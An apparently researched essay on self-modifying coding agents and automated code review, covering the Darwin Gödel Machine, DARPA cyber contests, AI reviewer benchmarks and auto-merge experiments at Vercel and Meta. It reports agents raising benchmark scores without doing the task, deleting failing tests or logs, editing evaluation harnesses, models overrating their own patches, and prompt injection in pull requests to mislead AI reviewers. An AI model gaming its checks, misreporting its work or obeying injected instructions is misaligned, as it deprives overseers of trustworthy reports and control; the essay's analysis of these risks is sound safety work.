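The strictest design for a self-modifying system adopts a change only after proving that it is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One does the ordinary work, and the other searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now is more useful than keeping the current one. Once the machine finds both, it makes the switch, which may rewrite everything, including the part that searches for proofs.

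Usefulness has an exact definition here, typically

utility = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

where r(t) is the reward at time step t, T is the end of the machine's life, and E is the expected value given what the machine knows. Time spent searching for proofs counts as a cost. "Leaving the current program alone" includes searching further and perhaps finding something better, so the machine accepts a change only if it can prove that waiting isn't worthwhile. This stops it from settling for a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

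The proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program, the rewards and the environment. A pricing service could perhaps prove that a faster discount function charges the same as the old one for every possible order. It couldn't prove that a new offer will bring in more money, because that depends on customers' behavior, which nobody can reliably describe in axioms.

Schmidhuber gives two more general reasons why a proof may be unavailable. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic has true statements it can't prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore some changes that would help. A real machine also has limited time and memory, and may not find a proof that exists. For AI systems, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes such proofs as impossible in practice without restrictive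 assumptions. For example, a new testing tool designed for one setup may confuse a coding agent in another.

Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. But programmers adopt changes on weaker evidence every day, and most of them work. A proof also covers only the goal someone wrote down. If the pricing service's goal were today's revenue, it could correctly prove that double rounding is an improvement.

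### Eighty versions in two weeks

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It begins with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and builds an archive of modified versions. Only the code around the model changes, such as its tools, prompts and working steps. The model itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same. Each new version goes through four steps:

1. **Pick a parent from the archive.** An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. It never reaches zero.
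2. **Propose and write a change.** The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature, and then adds that feature to its own code as if it were any other programming task.
3. **Score the result.** On SWE-bench Verified, the new agent first tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents try another 140.
4. **Keep it or discard it.** An agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code.

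A new version doesn't have to beat its parent to stay in the archive. The best agent on SWE-bench descended from two versions that scored worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, a poor change made later improvements harder. When they had the original agent do all the editing, improvement soon slowed.

The table shows the results after 80 rounds. Polyglot is a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages, and the agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve them.

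| Tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The best Polyglot agent did worse on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks, while the first agent did about the same on both. Some of that drop probably comes from choosing the top scorer among many versions, since the highest score usually owes a little to luck. If a service always switched to its highest-scoring version, that score would therefore tend to overstate how well the version performs.

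Most of the gain seems real. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark it had never encountered. Its new features were sensible and fairly ordinary, such as viewing a file by line numbers, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

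One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred what Zhang and colleagues call significant charges for using the model. It produced a new version roughly every four hours, about as long as Google's median review took. So removing human approval doesn't make each change quick if the automatic scoring is thorough.

The agents couldn't change how the archive worked or how parents were chosen. They ran with time limits in a sandbox, which isolates programs from other systems, while the researchers monitored the changes. Nobody deployed them in real development work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can improve its own tools, but not evidence of how safe such an agent would be in production.

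### Higher scores and different gates in 2026

Later systems have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, with 56.7% (34 tasks) from Wang and colleagues and 78.3% (47 tasks) from Liu and colleagues. The systems ran on different models, so the higher scores may come more from better models than from better self-modification.

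Some of the new designs choose parent agents differently from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores well on coding tasks is also good at improving itself. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. This can favour a mediocre agent whose changes later prove useful.

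Other designs give the agent more evidence before it edits. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that earlier agents typically changed themselves after studying one failed attempt at one task. Its system can also compare one agent's attempts at several tasks, or different agents' attempts at the same task. A pricing service that relied on only one complaint might correct the price of pens but leave the double rounding in place for everything else.

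Researchers have both loosened and tightened the outside checks on systems that rewrite their own code. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Live-SWE-Agent changes its tools while working on a task (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). By contrast, AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, which makes it harder for the system to adapt to the test.

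### When the score and the logs are within reach

A benchmark score is a proxy for what people want, and some variants of self-improving agents have raised their score without doing the task. This can happen without intent, because the search keeps whatever scores well. If one change in 100 exploits a flaw in the scoring, a run of 80 changes has a 55% chance of including at least one such change. The version containing it is then more likely to become a parent of later versions because of its high score.

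Ordinary tests have the same weakness, but with a pull request the tests and the record of changes are separate from the program, so if a coding agent deletes a failing test, the deletion appears in the diff. A self-modifying service that stops recording failed checks leaves a log that shows no failures. The pricing service might also delete its old versions to save disk space, which wouldn't lower its score. The shop then couldn't trace a wrong price to a version or switch back to an earlier one.

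The remedy is to keep the tests, logs, old versions and off switch under a separate account that the service can't write to. This boundary needs to be defined carefully. Zhang and colleagues' ethics statement, for example, limits self-improvement to the agent's own code "and evaluation harnesses", the programs that run the tests. This may only mean that the agents worked within those programs, but taken literally, it would let the agents edit the programs that scored them.

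Errors can also build on earlier errors, because a faulty coding agent, unlike a faulty discount function, writes its own replacement. If one version misreads its logs, it will propose the wrong next feature, and its descendants may inherit the misreading. An archive lets people return to an earlier branch, but only after somebody notices the error. If a fault enters at version 10 and is found at version 60, every descendant of version 10 is suspect, including those with useful improvements. By then the code may also be hard to follow, which Zhang and colleagues list among the dangers of repeated self-modification.

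### Live patches in 2016

The US defence research agency DARPA has tested machine-written patches in two contests. In the first, the patches went live without human approval. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes the aim as finding flaws, writing patches and "deploying them on a network in real time". In the final on 4 August 2016, seven systems defended their own copies of purpose-built programs and attacked their rivals' copies. The final ran for 96 rounds over about nine hours (Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*). The systems produced 421 replacement programs, according to eWeek.

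The scoring put a price on patches. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain that each program's score for a round was the product of three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a program failed functional tests or used too many resources. Security was 2 if no rival attacked the program successfully, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation ranged from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals the system attacked successfully. The organisers multiplied the result by 100.

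Installing a patch took a program out of service for one round, so its availability and score for that round were zero. For a system that made no successful attacks, an unpatched program earned 200 points a round, or 100 if somebody broke into it. A good patch for a program under constant attack therefore lost 100 points in the first round and gained 100 in every later one. A patch for a program that nobody attacked lost 200 points and gained nothing. If a bad patch cut availability to 0.4, the program earned 80 points a round, less than the 100 it would have earned if it had been left unpatched and broken into.

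At least two systems significantly degraded their own services with flawed patches. One of them never replaced a program a second time, even after learning that its patch had reduced availability to zero, because its team had made a last-minute decision to remove the code that responded to poor availability. Another system automatically reverted to the original program when availability was poor. Because it relied on measured availability, it sometimes reverted a healthy replacement when an unrelated program on the same machine was using too much processing power.

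Some teams also found ways around the scoring rules. The organisers wanted to reward patches that corrected particular flaws, so they penalised the extra memory and processing that generic defences need. They had also padded the small programs with an unnecessary document and a pointless calculation, so that the overhead of a modest patch would look small. Teams could delete this padding to offset the overhead of a generic defence.

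A calculation in fuzyll's blog post *the only winning move* (2016) suggests that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points and finished third. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042, only about 4% more, although it was inactive for roughly the last 30 rounds. The calculation may overstate the idle system's score because it leaves out attacks that failed against every patched program but would have worked on the original.

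Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 programs, so preventive patches often lowered scores without stopping an attack. But on the real internet, a flaw that nobody exploits on the first day may still be worth fixing. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) treats the contest as a warning that reducing security to one number can reward poor security.

### Expert inspection in 2025

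DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source programs, mostly with flaws the organisers had planted. In the August 2025 final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. They submitted their patches to the organisers instead of installing them in live services, and people inspected the patches after the competition, as *PatchIsland* (2026) explains.

The systems patched 43 of the known flaws, which number 70 in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* and 63 in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). According to DARPA, the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each successful task, such as patching a flaw or proving that one exists, cost about $152.

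Human inspection caught many wrong patches that a fully automatic pipeline would have released. After the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the same flaws to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and to a minimal patching agent from the winning team's system. They used automatic checks to test whether each patched program built, passed its functional tests and withstood the known attack. Of the patches that passed, experts judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the patching agent's 57 (46%) to be wrong.

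The better contest systems did more checking and made fewer mistakes. Two of the more accurate finalists, including the winner, got about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, shows a higher failure rate when counted by flaw, as the team submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws and received credit for 31. All these systems used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

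Many of the wrong patches would have become subtle bugs. Some stopped an endless loop with an arbitrary limit on the number of steps instead of fixing the cause. One gave images the wrong colours at the edges, and another introduced a memory leak. A patch that only hides a crash may still leave users better off than before, but the wrong colours would affect users even when nobody was attacking them.

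In the contest, the only penalty for a bad patch was a small loss of points. If half of a team's submissions on a challenge were wrong, the team lost 6% of its score for that challenge. The penalties still moved Theori from second place to third, because it had submitted bursts of invalid work on a few challenges.

Trying to break a patch before accepting it also helps. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that attacks its own repairs and corrects them, at an average cost of $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt. Its patches held up better against attacks it hadn't used in testing, although in most cases the two methods did equally well. The extra cost is tiny compared with that of a break-in, so the check is probably worth running on every security patch.

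The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from the US health research agency that co-sponsored the contest, lists 18 such flaws and 11 patches. The organisers reported the flaws to the projects' maintainers, so people still decided whether to change the real software.

### Claude's part in building its successor

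An AI lab's work on its next model is a slower loop. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure.

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the tools around a fixed model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggested that an agent could also rewrite the scripts that train its model, but left that for future work because training takes so much computing power. At a lab, an existing model can help write those scripts, and training then produces a separate new model. The old model keeps running unchanged, so the lab can test the new one before anyone else uses it and can go back to the old one.

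People have more chances to intervene when a system rewrites its training code than when a service rewrites itself in production. But a bug in training code can be very hard to notice. If a script accidentally drops one kind of example, training may finish normally and produce a model that is slightly worse at something nobody tests. That model may then write code for the next one. Fixing the bug later may mean repeating an expensive training run, which takes much longer than undoing a change by switching off a feature flag.

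The protection human supervision gives depends on what the supervisors examine. An engineer who repeats a key experiment provides a much stronger check than one who approves a summary written by the model that did the work.

### What self-modification could do better

Speed is the best argument for live repair, particularly when attackers are already using a flaw. If the shop's payment page lets them read card numbers, every hour of waiting for a reviewer exposes more customers. Rolling back may not help, because older versions may have the same hole. Turning the page off with a flag would stop the attack, but the shop would lose sales. Automatic repair has a clear advantage here over a flag or an old build, provided a bad patch can't do more damage than the attack.

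A repair system could also help when nobody is on call. A small shop has no engineer awake overnight, and many open-source projects have one unpaid maintainer. But the repair system itself has to keep working. Three of the seven finalists in 2025 had severe stability problems within six days, and Zhang, Park and colleagues suspect that two of them ran out of disk space while handling one very large program. An unattended repair system therefore needs a simple backup, such as a separate program that takes the shop's payment page offline if the repair system stops responding.

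Self-modification may also produce solutions that nobody specified. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had checked, without being told which tools to build. In the 2025 contest, three systems fixed flaws they had no working attack for, after some of them detected the same mistake repeated in one large function.

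But a system can search for such solutions without releasing each one. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 agents in two weeks, and a team that wanted to use the best one could review it in an afternoon. The shop's pricing service could try hundreds of discount functions on past orders overnight, and a developer could read the best one in the morning and ask why it rounds twice. The shop would still get most of the benefit of the search.

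## Can an AI reviewer do the human reviewer's work?

An AI reviewer could read the pricing service's best discount function overnight, in about ten minutes, instead of leaving it for a developer to review in the morning. In one large 2026 test, the best AI reviewer found 72% of the known bugs in open-source code. But AI reviewers did worse on a company's private code, and in another test the most thorough one rejected more than half of the sound code changes.

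### From a diff to a list of findings

An AI reviewer is usually a coding agent told to look for problems in a change. It gets the diff, the author's title and description, and often a copy of the repository, so it can open files outside the diff and search for related code. This gives it a fair chance of finding the refund service's copy of the old rounding rule, which a colleague would have to remember.

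An AI reviewer can also run the code, but it rarely does. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had ten models review pull requests and recorded every step. Reading and searching made up 75% of the steps, and running code only 8%. Claude Opus 5's reviews were about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, with a median of 35 steps compared with 17.

Every finding takes up a developer's time, so review tools filter out the doubtful ones. According to the help page for Anthropic's tool, several agents work at once, each looking for a different class of problem, and a further step checks their findings against how the code behaves. The tool then merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and comments on the relevant lines. Filtering can also remove real bugs. When Yang and colleagues asked for a more complete list instead of only the important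 findings, detection rose by up to 5.8 points at about 10% more cost, although Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing.

The effect of a mistake depends on what the tool is allowed to do. If it can only comment, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. If it can block a merge, a false alarm also delays a sound change, and if it can approve a merge, a missed bug may go straight to customers. Anthropic's tool only comments, while Copilot's approval can now count toward the required number of approvals. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system in which an AI reviewer can block any new analysis tool, but a person decides which tools join the trusted version.

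### The case against mandatory human review

Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, because they can find defects, enforce a consistent style and write explanations that keep the team informed. He calls it a dead end to have agents write code and require people to review it. In his view, a person faced with hundreds of plausible lines approves them because the tests pass and careful reading would take too long, so the approval provides no real assurance. Meanwhile, the review queue grows as the agents write more.

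His proposal is milder than his title suggests. An independent agent would review each change, and people would step in if the agent was unsure or if the change was high-risk, introduced a new architecture or was subject to regulation. He presents no new measurements, so his argument depends on the evidence he cites.

Monperrus's premise about the queue is well supported, since the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled at the company that set out to double its output. His claim that approvals become empty has less support. He cites Czerwonka and colleagues for it, but they wrote in 2015, long before coding agents. In the Harvard study of 655 firms, human reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of changes after their firms adopted AI, so at least some reviewers were still reading the code.

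He cites agents' scores on SWE-bench as evidence that they are capable enough. But an agent on SWE-bench starts with a description of a known bug, while a reviewer has to work out whether there is a bug at all.

He also describes AI reviews as instantaneous and deterministic, but Claude Opus 5 took almost ten minutes per review in Yang and colleagues' test, and Zhou found that GPT models sometimes gave different verdicts on the same change. Human reviews are still far slower, typically taking 4 to 24 hours.

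Whether AI review costs less than human review depends on the size of the change. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, carefully reading Google's median change of 24 lines costs about $12, and a 1,000-line rewrite costs $500. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average of $15 to $25 and 20 minutes per review, with larger changes costing more. Some developers doubted that this would be practical for teams with many pull requests, according to InfoQ (2026). But Yang and colleagues paid only about $3 per review for Claude Opus 5, so price is unlikely to be the reason people remain in the process.

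### Bugs found and false alarms

To measure detection, Yang and colleagues collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. They gave an agent the repository as it stood at the time, without saying there was a bug. The agent succeeded if one of its five most severe findings matched the known bug.

Their open-source set has 1,000 such tasks from 98 projects. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half the bug got past review. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs in the first group and 64.2% in the second, or 71.9% overall. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%, so figures for older models are probably too low for current ones.

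This benchmark measures only detection. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and the benchmark doesn't show how many of the others were real problems.

On 800 tasks from a company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. In that set, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source set, but that difference explained only a fifth of the drop. The shop's pricing code is also private, so it can probably expect less than 71.9%.

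Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of a scientific toolkit, and 47 of them passed the automatic checks. The AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 46 of those 47, but it also rejected 40 of 69 changes that had no planted defect.

Suppose the shop used this reviewer on 1,000 changes, of which 100 were defective. At the same rates, it would stop about 98 of the defective changes and reject about 520 of the 900 sound ones, so five in six rejections would be false alarms. That share may be too high, because most of the objections to sound changes were about real weaknesses, such as incomplete tests. The detection rate may also be too high, because 11 of the planted defects came from objections that the system's AI reviewer had raised in earlier work.

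*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower detection rates on 174 pull requests with known defects. The best systems found about a third of the defects. These systems used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and simpler methods than an agent that explores the repository. Google's commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers but not decide what gets merged.

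| Source and reviewer | Known defects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, open-source code | 71.9% | not measured |
| Zhou, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 of 47 | 40 of 69 sound changes rejected |
| Zhou, range across eight models | 31 to 46 of 47 | 0 to 40 of 69 sound changes rejected |
| Pereira and colleagues, Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | about 22% of comments not useful |
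| Anthropic's own report on its tool | not reported | under 1% of findings marked incorrect |

Anthropic's figure comes from its own engineers, and the company sells the tool. An engineer who ignores a wrong finding may not mark it, so the true rate of wrong findings could be higher. Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the tool. This shows that the tool comments on many changes that people had passed with little comment, but without a count of missed bugs, it doesn't show whether the tool could replace human reviewers.

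In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,109 pull requests from real projects, mostly ones with comments but no formal verdict. Maintainers merged 45.2% of the pull requests on which only AI reviewers commented and 68.4% of those on which only people commented. In 59 of the 98 pull requests that had only AI reviewers' comments and that maintainers closed without merging, at most 30% of the comments raised a substantive problem.

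Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that noisy comments contribute to abandonment. But maintainers may leave unwanted pull requests to the bots, in which case the lack of human comments is a result of rejection. The classification also relied partly on keywords, and GitHub's security scanner, which isn't a general reviewer, had commented on 36 of the 98 pull requests. The study therefore provides little evidence about how many bugs AI reviewers find.

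### When two reviewers miss the same bug

A second reviewer helps only with the bugs that the first one misses. If the first misses a share p of defects and the second a share q, the share that both miss is

p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if knowing that one reviewer missed a defect tells us nothing about whether the other did. The second term comes from the definition of correlation, which is the amount by which joint misses exceed p × q, divided by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)).

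Suppose one reviewer misses 40% of defects and the other 30%. The square root is then about 0.224.

| Correlation | Both miss | Extra defects the second reviewer catches, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 280 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 168 |
| 0.8 (about the maximum here) | 30% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, nearly twice as many bugs get past both reviewers as when their misses are independent.

Yang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much human and AI reviewers' misses overlap. The researchers built their set of bugs so that human reviewers had missed half of them. Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1% of all the bugs. If its misses were independent of the human reviewers', both would have missed 14.1%. Both actually missed 17.9%, which implies a correlation of about 0.17. Together they caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for human reviewers alone and 71.9% for Claude Opus 5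 alone.

The true correlation is probably higher, because the set contains only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and a bug that nobody has noticed is likely to be hard for both people and AI to find. The estimate of 82.1% also assumes that people keep reviewing as they did before. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to a larger number of minor issues, but didn't help them find additional serious ones or save them time.

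A deliberate attack could make AI reviewers' misses almost perfectly correlated. Monperrus acknowledges that an attacker could hide instructions in a pull request to manipulate the agent reading it. If the attack works on one copy of a model, it will probably work on the others, so adding copies provides little protection.

### Can a model check its own code?

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated their patches as more correct when they judged them in the same conversation where they wrote them, especially when the patches were faulty. Having the model judge the patch in a new conversation largely removed the bias. That takes almost no extra effort, so a coding agent's assurance that it has checked its own work shouldn't count as a review.

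A model that reviews its own code in a new conversation has no new knowledge, so a different model might catch more mistakes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 116 programming-contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then each reviewed both sets. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but couldn't run it.

| Author | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
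|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's errors than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude was also the stronger programmer on these problems. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's errors than Claude did, and it broke 13 working solutions. Ten errors are too few for a firm conclusion, but in this table a reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence.

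In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found a larger benefit from mixing models. Song planted 150 errors in code and documents that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may again have come from the models' ability rather than from mixing them. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the model's raw output, and Song describes them as unverified.

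Yang and colleagues found no benefit from mixing models. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs, averaged over the two halves of the open-source set. Merging three of its reviews raised this to 60.8%, and merging reviews from three different models gave 59.8%. Both methods cost more than three times as much as a single review. Another agent merged the findings, and only the top five counted, so a bug that only one model noticed could easily drop off the list.

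These results don't directly contradict each other, because Song tested models on text that one of them had written, while Yang and colleagues used changes dating back to 2015, many of which people must have written. Mixing models may help most when one of them wrote the code. Song cites research by Kim and colleagues which found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so the benefit could shrink as models improve.

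Monperrus suggests having several agents review each change and requiring them all to agree before it is approved. This would reduce missed bugs but increase false alarms. If two reviewers each independently reject 20% of sound changes, 36% will be rejected by at least one reviewer.

### Unwritten rules, shared knowledge and responsibility

An AI reviewer can check code only against what it can read or already knows. In the "Spend $50, get $10 off" example, the code and the tests both deny the discount to an order of exactly $50. If the agent's description of the change contains the same error, the whole pull request is consistent but wrong. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case in which every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both claimed that it worked.

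In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted bugs that broke specialist rules and gave the code to four AI tools without stating the rules. One bug broke a medical billing rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. All four tools missed it in all five attempts. In another function, Zietsman swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude's reviews affirmed that the swapped values were correct, while Google's Gemini caught the mistake every time. A different model can therefore help if its training happens to have covered the rule.

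Tests written from the rules caught every bug, though Zietsman knew where the bugs were when writing the tests. The experiments were tiny, but they support the sensible response of writing the rules down. Written rules also help human reviewers, who may not know what marketing meant either. But a colleague who attended the marketing meeting may know a rule that nobody wrote down.

Human review also leaves a second person who understands the code. Monperrus replies that agents can explain any change on demand, more fully than a busy colleague would. He accepts that teams may lose informal conversations and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring. These would help, but they would use some of the time saved by skipping human review. An explanation on demand is also less useful during an outage, when an engineer who has never seen the code has to decide quickly whether the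 explanation is right.

Human reviewers also seem better at keeping code easy to change. In Yang and colleagues' data, they did better than agents on maintainability problems but worse on severe bugs and reliability. A team that relied only on AI review might therefore have fewer crashes at first but a codebase that gradually became harder to work with.

Finally, a model can't take responsibility for a decision. If the discount function overcharges customers, the shop needs somebody who can explain why it went live and has the authority to put things right. For the routine changes that Monperrus would let agents approve, the manager who turned on automatic approval could take responsibility for that policy, but couldn't explain a particular change without reading it.

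An approval without comments may provide little more than the reviewer's name. If the reviewer hasn't read the code, an AI reviewer would probably catch more bugs, and the team would lose very little shared knowledge by making the switch. The team would lose much more by replacing a colleague who reads the code carefully and knows the business rules.

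## What has happened where code shipped without human approval?

Several companies now let low-risk changes reach users without human approval. Those that have published results report much shorter waits and very few reverts, though they mostly chose changes that were unlikely to go wrong. The data losses that made the news came from agents that could act directly on live systems, with no pull request to review.

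### Vercel's experiment

Vercel hosts websites and sells tools for building them. It keeps its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards in one repository, which gets more than 400 pull requests a week. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, explain why the company began letting some of them merge without a person's approval. The average pull request took 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review, yet people approved more than half without a comment and 18% in under five minutes.

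Vercel had Google's Gemini model label each pull request as high or low risk, based on its diff, title and description. High-risk changes are those that affect authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. Low-risk changes are those to appearance, tests, documentation, code structure or feature flags that are off. The model must quote lines from the diff before it gives a label, and it chooses low risk if it finds no evidence of risk. Regardless of the model's label, a change to 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and changes to files with a designated owner always need a person's approval.

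The label describes how much harm a change could do, not whether it is correct. Vercel describes no step in which the model looks for bugs, so a mistake in a low-risk change goes live unless it fails an automated test. If the shop used this system, a rewrite of its discount function should go to a person for review because it affects payments, but a change to the page that displays the discounted price might not.

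The team decided in advance to stop the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or if engineers turned against it. It then went through three phases:

1. **Silent labels.** The model labelled every pull request, but nothing else changed. The team spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions.
2. **Visible labels.** Each pull request got a comment with the label and the reasons for it, and engineers could mark a label as wrong.
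3. **Enforcement.** Low-risk changes received automatic approval. High-risk changes received a warning and still needed a person. Authors could ask for a review of any change.

The limit on reverts was loose. If it applied to the whole repository, and 58% of changes skipped review while the rest were reverted at the same rate as before, the experiment would have stopped only once about 6% of the unreviewed changes had been reverted.

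Developers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two (0.39%) of the 513 that people reviewed. Unreviewed changes merged in a median of 0.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for reviewed ones. Across the repository, the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours.

### How much 671 changes can show

Phamous and colleagues write that skipping review made no measurable difference, but the experiment was too small to measure a modest one. The number of changes needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

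n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two revert rates. For a rise from 0.4% to 0.8%, n is about 5,800. Vercel would need more than half a year to collect that many at its current pace.

Finding no reverts among the 671 unreviewed changes still suggests that few such changes need reverting. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be only about 0.1%. But the two reverts among the reviewed changes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 1.4%, so we can't tell whether review helped, hurt or made no difference.

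Vercel also didn't assign changes to the two groups at random. People chose to review 513 changes (43%), and authors are more likely to ask for a review when they are unsure about a change, so the reviewed group may have been riskier from the start. About 70% of those reviews had no comments, so the experiment mostly compared unreviewed changes with ones approved without comment. It therefore provides little evidence of what a careful reviewer would have caught.

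Reverts are a poor measure of subtle bugs, and the experiment lasted only roughly three weeks (671 unreviewed changes at about 230 a week). Merging also shifted towards evenings and weekends, when fewer colleagues are around to notice a fault.

The classifier also makes mistakes. It labelled 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk, so about one in 13 received the low-risk label, though some of those were probably harmless or belonged to a designated owner. An attacker could also hide instructions in a pull request to get the low-risk label. Vercel removes invisible characters, gives the model no tools and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. It says the worst a successful attack could do is get one low-risk change approved. That understates the danger, because an attacker would be trying to get a high-risk change labelled as low risk.

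Only one rollback during the experiment followed an incident. It reversed a change to the code that redirects visitors between pages. The classifier had correctly labelled the change high risk, but human review failed to stop it. This one case is not enough to show that Vercel's old mandatory reviews were "theater", as the company calls them. The revert rate can't show that either, because it doesn't count the bad changes that reviewers stopped.

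Reviewers seemed to benefit from having less to read. Their load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got a first review in 9.0 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, although the warning on each of these changes may have prompted some of those comments. But reviewers rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk changes, the same share as before.

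### What other companies report

The largest system of this kind is Meta's RADAR. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. A model estimates how likely each change is to cause a production incident, an AI reviewer reads the code, and the usual tests have to pass. Changes written by bots merge after a delay, during which a person can object. Only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify by default. Some of those get a human review after merging, and others get none.

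Meta adds a safeguard that Vercel's account doesn't mention. Its coding agent's changes can merge automatically only if the set of instructions behind them has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and has had few reverts. A set of instructions that starts causing problems therefore loses automatic approval, even if each change looks safe.

Changes that went through RADAR were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Most of that gap could come from RADAR selecting safer changes. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents, which makes a flagged change 13.5 times as likely to cause one as an unflagged change. RADAR selects changes that are safer than the unflagged 90% in that example, so its low incident rate doesn't show that automatic approval is safer than human review.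 Adams and colleagues say that their comparison isn't causal.

They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of 70% or 77%.

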